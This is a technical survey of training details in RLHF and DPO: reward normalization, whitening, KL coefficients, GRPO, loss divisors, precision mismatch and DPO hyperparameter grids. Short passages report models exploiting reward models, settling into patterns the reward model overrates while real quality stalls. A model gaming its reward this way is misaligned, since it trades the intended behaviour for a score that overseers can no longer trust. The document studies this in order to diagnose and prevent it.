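Adding a constant $c$ to every score changes nothing in the ideal solution:

$$\mathbb{E}[r + c] - k\,\text{KL} = \big(\mathbb{E}[r] - k\,\text{KL}\big) + c$$

Every possible model gains the same $c$, so the best one stays the best. This argument works only if every response receives the constant, and a response without an EOS token doesn't, because its score is −1 regardless of the reward model's zero point.

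Suppose that complete summaries score +3 on average. A summary without an EOS token gets a fixed score of −1, which is 4 points lower, so PPO teaches the model to finish. Subtracting 6 from all of the reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks complete summaries, but it lowers their average to −3. The fixed −1 then rewards unfinished summaries, because it is 2 points above the score of a typical complete one.

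The 2019 code gave −1 to responses without a period between tokens 16 and 24, which was one standard deviation below the average score of the pretrained model's text. With the 2020 normalization, −1 is one point below the average score of human summaries, and the SFT model's own summaries may well score lower than that. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to the smallest SFT model's complete summaries of two example posts. Two examples are too few to estimate the average, but if a run started with scores like these, unfinished text would receive a higher reward than finished text until the model's summaries scored above −1.

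TRL has since changed how it scores unfinished responses. In June 2024, its trainer replaced their scores with a fixed value. In Hugging Face's July 2026 documentation, *PPO Trainer*, the trainer instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward model's score. A shift in the zero point no longer matters, because it affects finished and unfinished responses equally. However, the score for an unfinished response now comes from a token where the reward model's loss never applied. Scores at such tokens are almost always negative, so the real punishment is probably larger than the penalty a user sets.

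### The scale of the score

Unlike the zero point, the spread of the scores has a meaning, because Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to predict log odds. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation $\sigma_r$ discards this unit and also changes the KL penalty:

$$\frac{r}{\sigma_r} - k\,\text{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\big(r - k\,\sigma_r\,\text{KL}\big)$$

The factor in front doesn't affect which model is best, but the KL coefficient is now effectively $k\sigma_r$. On the validation data, the scores of the three reward models in the 2024 replication had standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91, from the smallest model to the largest. Dividing by these values while keeping the coefficient at 0.05 would give effective coefficients of 0.083, 0.068 and 0.096. This is a considerable change, given how sensitive the final KL was to the coefficient in OpenAI's runs.

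*ppo norm* (2023), a blog post on the algebra of these tricks, concludes that reward normalization is unnecessary because changing the KL coefficient has the same effect. This is true for the ideal solution, as long as no fixed score such as −1 is used. Normalization can still be convenient because it makes the KL coefficient roughly transferable between reward models.

OpenAI's 2019 code had a second safeguard, a controller that adjusted the KL coefficient during training. The coefficient started at 0.15, and the target KL was 6. While the KL was at least 20% above the target, the controller raised the coefficient by about 2% per 1,000 samples, and it lowered the coefficient at the same rate while the KL was at least 20% below. Over a long run, this would compensate for a wrongly scaled reward. The 2024 replication lists only a single coefficient of 0.05, which provides no such correction.

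### Whitening the rewards

Whitening comes later in the pipeline, after the trainer has combined the score with the KL penalties into one reward per token. OpenAI's 2019 code takes all the token rewards in a minibatch, subtracts their mean $m$, divides by their standard deviation $s$ and then adds the mean back:

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The first term divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so their balance and the effective KL coefficient don't change. The trainer later whitens the advantages too, this time setting their mean to zero, and this whitening cancels the common factor in the policy update.

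The second term is a constant that every token receives. In the 2019 style tasks, the model always sampled 24 tokens, so the constant added the same total to every response and was harmless. Summaries vary in length, so if only real tokens receive the constant, a negative value penalizes each additional token and a positive value rewards it.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained models with and without whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and beat the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about equally well, so the lower win rate seems to come from the length. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the summaries were shorter, but the constant is an obvious candidate.

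Its sign depends on the scores. The following table assumes that every response has 40 tokens and gets the same score at the end, and it ignores the small KL penalties. The middle row uses 4.5, the score of the only completion for which the replication shows token rewards.

| Score at the end | Mean $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Constant per token | Constant in original reward points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
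| −1 | −0.025 | 0.16 | +0.135 | +0.021 |
| 4.5 | 0.113 | 0.70 | −0.048 | −0.033 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 1.25 | +0.040 | +0.050 |

For 40-token responses, the constant is negative when the score is between 0 and about 6.4. Scores of trained models plausibly fall in this range, so the constant would favour shorter summaries, as observed. At a score of 4.5, ten more tokens lower the reward by 0.33 points. Under the log-odds reading, a summary that is ten tokens longer must win about 58% of comparisons with the shorter one to offset this. Early in training, when scores may still be negative, the same code would favour longer summaries.

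The blog post *ppo norm* notes that the constant changes the return by an amount that depends on the remaining length, but argues that the value model can learn to predict roughly how many tokens remain. The advantage subtracts the value model's prediction, so the effect should disappear.

That works for the average length but not for the decision to stop. Suppose a model is equally likely to end its summary or write ten more tokens, and the constant is −0.048. A perfect value model predicts that the constant will contribute −0.24, based on an average of five more tokens. Stopping then turns out 0.24 better than predicted and continuing 0.24 worse, so PPO still makes stopping more likely. The value model could cancel the effect only if its prediction used the actual length, which is not yet determined at that point.

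The treatment of padding raises a more serious doubt. In the 2024 pipeline, every response occupies 53 positions, with padding after the EOS token. If the constant also applies to the padding positions and they count in the return, every response again receives the same total and the incentive disappears. The whitening function that Huang and colleagues show has no mask, and they don't say whether their trainer removes the padding afterwards.

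Side effects of the rescaling might also explain the shorter summaries. In the middle row of the table, dividing by 0.70 makes all rewards 1.4 times as large. The value model started from the reward model, so its first predictions no longer match the scale of the returns. PPO also limits how far each value prediction can move in one round of updates, here to 0.2, which is tighter relative to the larger rewards. It's not obvious why either effect would shorten summaries in particular, but the published results don't rule them out.

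A third set of runs could separate these explanations by dividing the rewards by $s$ and leaving out the constant. This would keep the rescaling but remove the pressure on length. If the summaries still came out shorter, the constant would not be the cause. Hugging Face's documented trainer, which follows the 2024 replication, leaves reward whitening off by default.

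## Experiments that switch single PPO details on and off

A replication shows that a set of details works together, but not which details the result depends on. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they train the same model several times and change one detail at a time. The first large PPO ablations on language models date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Most newer ablations train on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and there is no reward model to exploit, so their results may not carry over to preference training.

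### Clipping rewards and normalizing advantages

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model to be helpful and harmless. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the loss converged smoothly, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The model had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. This problem was visible in the growing KL divergence, longer responses and falling perplexity, but not in the reward or loss. The falling perplexity meant that the model assigned higher probability to its own text.

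Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made almost no difference. Training was more stable when Zheng and colleagues also subtracted the mean $m$ and cut off the result at a limit $\delta$:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-m}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

If the normalized scores follow a bell curve and $\delta$ is 0.3, about 76% of them hit one of the limits. The model then learns little more than whether a response was above or below average, and it gets no extra reward for a response that the reward model greatly overrates. But even at this setting the warning signs kept rising slowly, so clipping probably only delayed the collapse. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect. Some limits on rewards, advantages and value predictions interfered with each other when combined, and the paper advises against combining them freely.

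The quantitative evidence is stronger for advantage normalization, which whitens advantages and sets their mean to zero. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) added it to a basic PPO setup with a batch size of 64, then enlarged the batch, and finally updated the reference model as a moving average of the trained model. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

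| | HH-RLHF dialogue, reward score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

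The dialogue model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored by a reward model that was not used in training. The other columns show the share of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved within five attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContest). The programming reward is verifiable, with 10 points for a program that passes all tests and 0 for any other.

Basic PPO brought nearly all of the improvement on dialogue. On APPS it cut the share of solved introductory problems by more than half, and advantage normalization reversed almost all of that drop. Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest benefit, especially on code, but in their table normalization brings the larger gain at all three APPS levels. However, they added normalization before the larger batch, which might have reversed much of the same drop if they had added it first.

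The 10-point scale alone probably doesn't explain why advantage normalization mattered so much for code, because AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. But AdamW can't cancel an error in the value model. If the value model predicts a reward of 3 when the average is 1, most advantages are negative, and the update lowers the probability of most of what the model sampled. Subtracting the mean advantage corrects this. Normalization also keeps the scale of the advantages similar between batches with many passing programs and batches with hardly any. Xu and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

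Ivison and colleagues compared their own PPO code with four other open implementations. Of the eight details they list, advantage whitening is the only one that all five use. They did not normalize the rewards and found their runs robust to differences in score range between reward models.

### Normalizing within a group of responses

Many newer setups have no value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known PPO variant of this kind, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the result as the advantage of every token in that response.

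Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and earns 1 point per correct answer. With four correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. With one correct answer, it is 0.33, so the division triples them. The harder question thus gains about 50% in weight relative to the easier one, which is the largest effect possible with eight right-or-wrong answers. Reward-model scores have no such limit. Eight nearly identical responses whose scores differ by 0.01 would get advantages as large as eight responses whose scores differ by several points.

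Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested such choices on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using PPO's clipped loss without a value model and verifiable mathematics rewards. Dropping the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when nearly all rewards were the same, as on easy problems. The most robust choice was to take the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch, which avoids favouring one prompt over another. This choice and averaging the loss over tokens were together enough to beat GRPO and DAPO, a more elaborate variant, in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

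*Tricks or Traps?* reports that the effects of most techniques depended on the model, the data and the reward. Models that had already been through post-training gained only about 2% in accuracy from further training, which leaves little room for differences between techniques. Preference training usually starts from such a model.

### Two meanings of batch size

In a separate test with a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, Xu and colleagues found that larger batches improved results at every difficulty level of APPS. Sparse rewards may explain this. If 2% of sampled programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains no passing program 27% of the time, and the update then depends only on the value model's errors and the KL penalty. A batch of 512 almost always contains at least one passing program. Xu and colleagues also warn that a batch of 64 can harm the SFT model. They cite a score of 33.7%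 on introductory problems as evidence, but their main results list the same score for the SFT model.

Ivison and colleagues also raised the batch size from 64 to 512 when training the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with a reward model. The average benchmark score fell slightly, from 61.7 to 61.1, and training time dropped from 60 hours to 12. They enlarged only the batch of prompts for sampling and still updated the model on 64 responses at a time, so the last of the eight updates used responses from a model that was seven updates old.

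At first, this setup was severely unstable. The trainer computed all log-probabilities and value predictions only once per large batch, and the value model didn't learn fast enough to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing them before each small update solved the problem. With 256 prompts and four responses to each, every update averaged across four times as many responses, and the score recovered to 61.4. Training took 32 hours.

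A larger batch can mean more responses per update or older responses, and readers can't tell which if a paper reports only "batch size 512". Reusing responses also makes them older. Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass over each batch destabilized training, but Huang and colleagues used four passes in their summarization replication.

### The KL coefficient

Zheng and colleagues thought that limiting the model's drift was the key to stable PPO. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, training stayed stable for much longer than with clipped rewards alone. Each increase in the coefficient lowered both the reward and the drift. The paper contrasts this with earlier work at Anthropic, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw no significant effect.

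Xu and colleagues measured the effect on final results:

| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 7B model, reward score | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| APPS, 13B model, problems solved | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

On dialogue, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 removed about half of PPO's gain over the SFT model, whereas having no penalty reduced the gain very little. The apparent conflict with the 2023 result may arise because Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, so the table would not show whether a run without a penalty collapsed later. On code, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 gave nearly the same results. A passing program receives 10 points, enough to offset the penalty for a log-ratio of 50 at a coefficient of 0.2, so even the strongest penalty in the table was fairly weak compared with the reward.

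The moving-average reference model also weakens the penalty. It follows the model being trained, so the penalty measures recent drift, and older drift gradually stops counting. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference would keep the model too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks. Their ablation has no run with a fixed reference and a lower coefficient, so it doesn't show whether the moving average is better than penalizing less.

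The best coefficient also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. As the coefficient fell, overall performance dropped sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but was much less affected with a 70-billion-parameter one, for which they chose 0.0325 instead of 0.05. They attribute this to larger reward models being harder to exploit. Since they didn't normalize the scores, a narrower spread in the larger model's scores could also have favoured a smaller coefficient.

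Different benchmarks favoured different penalty coefficients in the same sweep. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the lowest coefficient, where accuracy on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K had fallen. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as its judge, so optimizing harder against the reward also raised the win rate. Similarly, when training ran for three epochs instead of one, AlpacaEval 2 results kept improving, while scores on GSM8K and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval rose and then declined. A team that tunes PPO on AlpacaEval 2 alone would choose too weak a penalty and train for too long.

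The KL coefficient mattered in all three studies, as it had in OpenAI's summarization runs, but the studies don't agree on a value that would work with another reward model.

### Details with little effect

Zheng and colleagues compared ways to initialize the value model, a question that the replications of OpenAI's code had left open. Starting from the reward model and starting from the SFT model with a random output layer gave similar results, differing mainly in early stability. Training the value model on its own before the first policy update made the start smoother, and they recommend this instead of a learning-rate warm-up. The smoother start fits the observation that a reward model's outputs before the EOS token predict value poorly.

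Changing the range for PPO's probability ratio and limiting the overall size of the gradient both had little effect in these runs. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied token choices, could stabilize training about as well as the KL penalty. But the bonus needed its own limit, and changing that limit by only 10% made training fail.

### Dividing the loss by response length

PPO's loss is a sum over tokens, and code has to turn the sums for a batch into one number. The choice of divisor determines how much each token counts. For a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 400, the three common methods give these weights:

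| Method | Token in the short response | Token in the long response |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Divide by a constant, here 2 × 1,000 tokens | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Under the first method, each token in a wrong 400-token answer receives a quarter of the penalty it would receive in a wrong 100-token answer. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer with little added penalty. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. The difference in overall scale between the second and third rows matters little, because the learning rate or AdamW can compensate for it.

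Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that all five open codebases they examined, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided the PPO loss by response length. They consider this a departure from PPO's formula and suspect that it comes from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. But *Tricks or Traps?* includes the division in its PPO objective, so readers can't tell whether a paper divided by response length if it reports only that it used PPO.

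To measure the effect, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using GRPO and a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter, while accuracy was similar. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison changes two details at once. It also doesn't measure the size of the length effect in PPO with a value model and a reward model.

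*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports a length bias in GRPO and traces much of it to incorrect responses. In a related fine-tuning method, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. There is less evidence that the divisor affects quality. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of training on correct and incorrect samples with the length bias removed and found the same trends.

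*Tricks or Traps?* found that weighting tokens equally helped base models but brought limited improvement to models that had already been post-trained. In preference training from an SFT model, the loss divisor is therefore more likely to affect response length than accuracy.

### Different probabilities from sampler and trainer

PPO implementations often sample responses with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the responses come from a slightly different model than the one the trainer updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through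 only a few subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change its probability considerably.

Number format has a large effect on the gap between the log-probabilities computed by the generation and training programs. The common 16-bit format BF16 stores 7 bits of a number's fractional part. FP16 stores 10, which makes it eight times as precise, but covers a narrower range. *Relax* (2026) compared the two formats on Qwen3-4B with GRPO and found an average gap of 0.0122 with BF16 and 0.0016 with FP16. The FP16 run reached positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

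A gap of 0.0122 changes a token's probability by about 1.2%, well within PPO's usual limit of 20%. But the errors accumulate over a response. If they were independent and followed a bell curve, the log-probability of a 1,000-token response would typically be off by about 0.5 with BF16 and 0.06 with FP16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured the mismatch over whole responses and found it about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16, where it grew with length. Before any further training, models performed about equally well in both formats, so switching to FP16 doesn't by itself improve answers. The mismatch should matter less in preference training on answers of a few hundred tokens than in training on long mathematical reasoning, though none of these measurements covers preference training.

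Trainers can also correct for the mismatch by weighting each token with

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where both probabilities come from the same weights. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.19, the token counts with a weight of 0.95. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, this corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which also came from the sampler.

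Sampling settings can cause a larger mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities than rounding does. Xu and colleagues sampled only from the 200 most probable tokens. If these hold 98% of the probability at some position, a trainer that computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary will underestimate the sampling probability of each by about 2%.

### One run per setting

The tables by Xu and colleagues give one number per setting and no error range, so the increase from 0.716 to 0.718 on dialogue could easily be noise. The collapse from 38.6% to 18.0% on code is harder to dismiss, but even a collapse can depend on the random seed. In the summarization replication by Huang and colleagues, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model degenerated while others did not. Comparing one run with a new detail to one run without it could have made that detail look essential. The shaded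 bands around the curves in *Tricks or Traps?* show how much a curve oscillates during training, so they don't measure how much separate runs differ.

Many of the newer results also come from Qwen models. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answer mathematics questions well without a chat template, and they suspect that the pretraining data included question-and-answer text. They therefore repeated the length comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with additional mathematics pretraining, and GRPO again produced longer responses than Dr. GRPO.

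The learning rate complicates comparisons between studies. Zheng and colleagues trained the model at 5e-7, Ivison and colleagues at 1e-6, and Xu and colleagues at 1e-5. A detail that keeps training from failing at 1e-5 may have no effect at a rate 20 times lower, so an ablation at one learning rate can't show whether PPO needs the detail or just smaller steps.

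## Grid searches over the DPO learning rate and beta

A grid search trains the same model once for every combination of several learning rates and betas, instead of relying on a single learning rate. This takes a lot of compute because each combination needs its own training run and evaluation. The grid search in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) took about 11,849 hours of H100 GPU time, including 3,395 for evaluation.

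### The Qwen3 grid

Mahadik and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 base models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same example answers. They then ran ordinary DPO for one epoch on 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open dataset from the OLMo 3 project. They trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also tried one to nine extra settings at each model size, mostly to cover learning rates that looked promising.

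The finished models were scored on eleven benchmarks. In the four chat benchmarks (Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating), a judge model compares each finished model's responses with those of other models. The seven static benchmarks use fixed answers or rules and cover science questions, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart. By the Elo formula, the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. None of the settings was extreme, with learning rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6 and betas from 0.01 to 0.08. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, equivalent to a 73.3% win rate, but the worst settings fell below the SFT model. If the 176 points refer to the best setting, the worst one lost about 119 points and would win only a third of comparisons with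 the SFT model.

### Measuring the cost of a wrong setting

Benchmarks have different scales, so Mahadik and colleagues standardize the scores before averaging them. From each score they subtract the benchmark's mean over the settings, and they divide the result by its standard deviation. The average of these values over a group of benchmarks is the setting's total score $Z$. The normalized regret of setting $i$ is then

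$$\text{Regret}_i = \frac{Z_{\max} - Z_i}{Z_{\max} - Z_{\min}}$$

where $Z_{\max}$ and $Z_{\min}$ are the total scores of the best and worst settings in the comparison. If the best setting scores 1.2, the worst −1.3 and the chosen one 0.2, the regret is 1.0 divided by 2.5, or 0.4. The best setting always has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

Regret measures where a setting lies within the grid, but not how much quality varies across settings. If all settings give nearly equal models, even a regret of 1 means almost no loss of quality. At 4 billion parameters, the Elo ratings span a wide range, so a high regret means a serious loss of quality.

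### From one model size to another

The table lists the best DPO learning rate and beta at each model size, so readers can check whether settings tuned on a small model can be reused on a large one. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the tested range.

| Model size | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6*, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
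| 1.7B | 8e-6*, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6*, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7*, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7*, 0.01 | 4e-6*, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6*, 0.02 |

Over all eleven benchmarks, the best learning rate rose between the two smallest models, then fell by a factor of 20 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The best beta stayed at 0.01, the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower still. For the learning rates marked with an asterisk, the true optimum may also lie outside the tested range.

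Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the nine core settings at each model size and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On the chat benchmarks, the correlation was 0.70 between the two smallest models and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three largest. Between a small and a large model it was always negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

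A learning rate of 4e-6 with a beta of 0.01 was the best core setting over all benchmarks at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Its regret was 0.997 at 4 billion, almost the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8 billion, so closeness in model size does not reliably predict whether a setting will transfer. Settings also transferred poorly between model families. Their rankings had a correlation of −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, and −0.40 between the two families' 8-billion-parameter models.

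Each setting had only one training run, so nobody knows how many of these reversals a second seed would reproduce. With nine settings, a single rank correlation is unlikely to be due to chance only if it reaches about 0.7 in either direction, and several of the reported values don't. All six correlations between small and large models are negative, which is more persuasive, although they aren't independent because they come from the same five sets of runs.

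Some winning settings also seem to have only narrowly beaten the alternatives. One of the paper's tables lists a learning rate of 1e-6 and a beta of 0.01 as the best core setting at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. Using either model's best setting on the 4-billion-parameter model should therefore give the same regret, but the paper reports regrets of 0.028 and 0.251. Perhaps the two analyses standardized the scores over different sets of runs, which would change how much weight each benchmark gets.

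### From one preference dataset to another

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine core settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. They then checked the regret of each dataset's best setting on the other dataset, across all eleven benchmarks.

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
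|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. The best settings on UltraFeedback all use the highest learning rate in the grid, and for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters they also use the highest beta, so the true optima for the two datasets may be even further apart.

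The paper attributes this to the preference data, but the length of training changed too. One epoch takes 2,031 steps on Dolci and only 469 on UltraFeedback. AdamW's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so at the same learning rate, a run with a quarter of the steps can move the weights about a quarter as far in total. The best learning rate for UltraFeedback is four times the best one for Dolci, but the two allow almost the same total movement. Multiplying the best learning rate by the number of steps gives 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback at 8 and 14 billion parameters.

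At 4 billion parameters the products differ by a factor of two, but the best rate for UltraFeedback may lie above the grid. Training length also doesn't obviously explain why a beta of 0.04 works best for the larger models on UltraFeedback. Separating the two causes would require training on a random 60,000 pairs from Dolci. If the best learning rate rose to 4e-6, the number of steps would be responsible, and a team could correct for it without a new search.

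Whatever the cause, a published learning rate of 1e-6 that worked on 250,000 preference pairs can be a poor choice for a team training on 60,000.

### Why validation loss selects badly

Picking the run with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs takes the least compute of any selection method. Mahadik and colleagues tried this with 1,300 pairs. Averaged over the five model sizes, the regret of the selected setting was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 overall. Choosing at random gives a regret of about 0.5 if scores are spread evenly between best and worst. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

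Part of the problem is that beta rescales the loss, so losses at different betas aren't directly comparable. But even when Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates only against others with the same beta, the correlation between a low loss and a high overall score ranged from −0.67 at the smallest size to 0.67 at the largest. These values are rough because each beta had only a few learning rates.

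They also tried the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, which doesn't depend on the scale of beta. It ranked the settings almost perfectly at the two smallest model sizes, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. At 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

A more basic reason is that both measures are computed on responses the model is given, while chat benchmarks test the responses it writes. A model can widen the gap between the two responses in a held-out pair while making both less probable. The probability they lose goes to other text, whose quality the loss does not measure.

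Validation loss looks more useful in an earlier set of runs from the same paper. Mahadik and colleagues had first used an automatic search that tried 20 settings per model size to minimize this loss. Across these settings, lower loss was associated with higher static scores (an average correlation of 0.67) but only weakly with higher chat scores (0.16). At 4 billion parameters, the run with the lowest loss ranked first of 19 on the static benchmarks and 16th on the chat benchmarks.

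These runs started from differently trained SFT models and searched betas up to 1, so their regrets aren't comparable with those of the main grid. The wider range may explain the better result, because validation loss might identify a setting under which the model barely learns even if it can't rank nine reasonable settings. Validation loss would then be useful for discarding failed runs, but not for picking the best of the rest.

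### Why chat and static benchmarks disagree

At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate is 4e-7 on chat benchmarks and 4e-6 on static ones, so the choice of evaluation can change the selected learning rate tenfold. The best learning rate is higher on static benchmarks for every Qwen3 model from 1.7 billion parameters upwards and for the two larger Llama models in the study. Only the smallest model in each family shows the reverse.

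Mahadik and colleagues don't isolate a cause, but the scoring method may contribute. Five of the seven static benchmarks don't have the model write anything, and only check which of several given answers it makes most probable. A high learning rate could spoil a model's prose without changing which answer is most probable, though a judge that reads whole responses would notice the worse prose.

The static average also combines benchmarks that rank the settings differently. The mean correlation between pairs of static benchmarks ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, depending on model size, and some pairs ranked the settings in nearly opposite order. For pairs of chat benchmarks, the mean correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, so the selected setting depends less on which one a team uses. This doesn't make the chat benchmarks more correct, since they all depend on a judge model and may share its biases.

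To check the influence of the judge, Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. For responses from models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two judges' overall chat rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar in quality to tell apart. This disagreement makes the reversed pattern at that size less convincing, and it is another reason not to tune on a very small stand-in for the target model.

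A single chat benchmark can still be misleading. On Llama 3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2's ranking of the nine settings correlated negatively with the rankings from the other three chat benchmarks (−0.42 to −0.17), which agreed closely with one another (at least 0.87). Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval's format, in which the judge answers with a single token and gives no reasons. Many DPO comparisons rely heavily on AlpacaEval, including several of those below.

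### Ranking runs before they finish

If settings don't transfer, a team has to test them on the target model, but it may not need to finish every run. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated checkpoints throughout training and compared the settings' rankings at each checkpoint with their final rankings. After 600 steps, about 30% of a Dolci run, the correlations over all eleven benchmarks were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest to the largest model. At 4 billion parameters, the top setting at this point also finished first.

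On UltraFeedback, the rankings of runs by chat performance at about 30% of training had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final rankings. But at 20% of training, the correlation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was only 0.08. It is therefore risky to keep only the leading run at a fixed early point, and safer to keep several.

Stopping the weaker runs early could save almost half the training compute. The 17 runs at 14 billion parameters took 2,809 GPU-hours, or about 165 each. At that rate, training nine settings to 30% and finishing only the best three would take about 790 GPU-hours, compared with 1,490 for all nine. These estimates exclude evaluation, which took more than a quarter of the study's total compute.

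The early checkpoints came from runs with a full-length learning-rate schedule, so the learning rate at step 600 was still 78% of its peak. These correlations don't show how well a short run, in which the learning rate falls to zero by step 600, predicts the full one.

Search software can also choose which settings to try. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several search methods using scores interpolated from their logged runs. With two runs in parallel and time for eight full runs in succession, the most consistent method beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations in the chat score. Random search already found settings about one standard deviation above the grid's average. With time for only two full runs in total, no method did detectably better than random choice.

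### Smaller sweeps with lower learning rates

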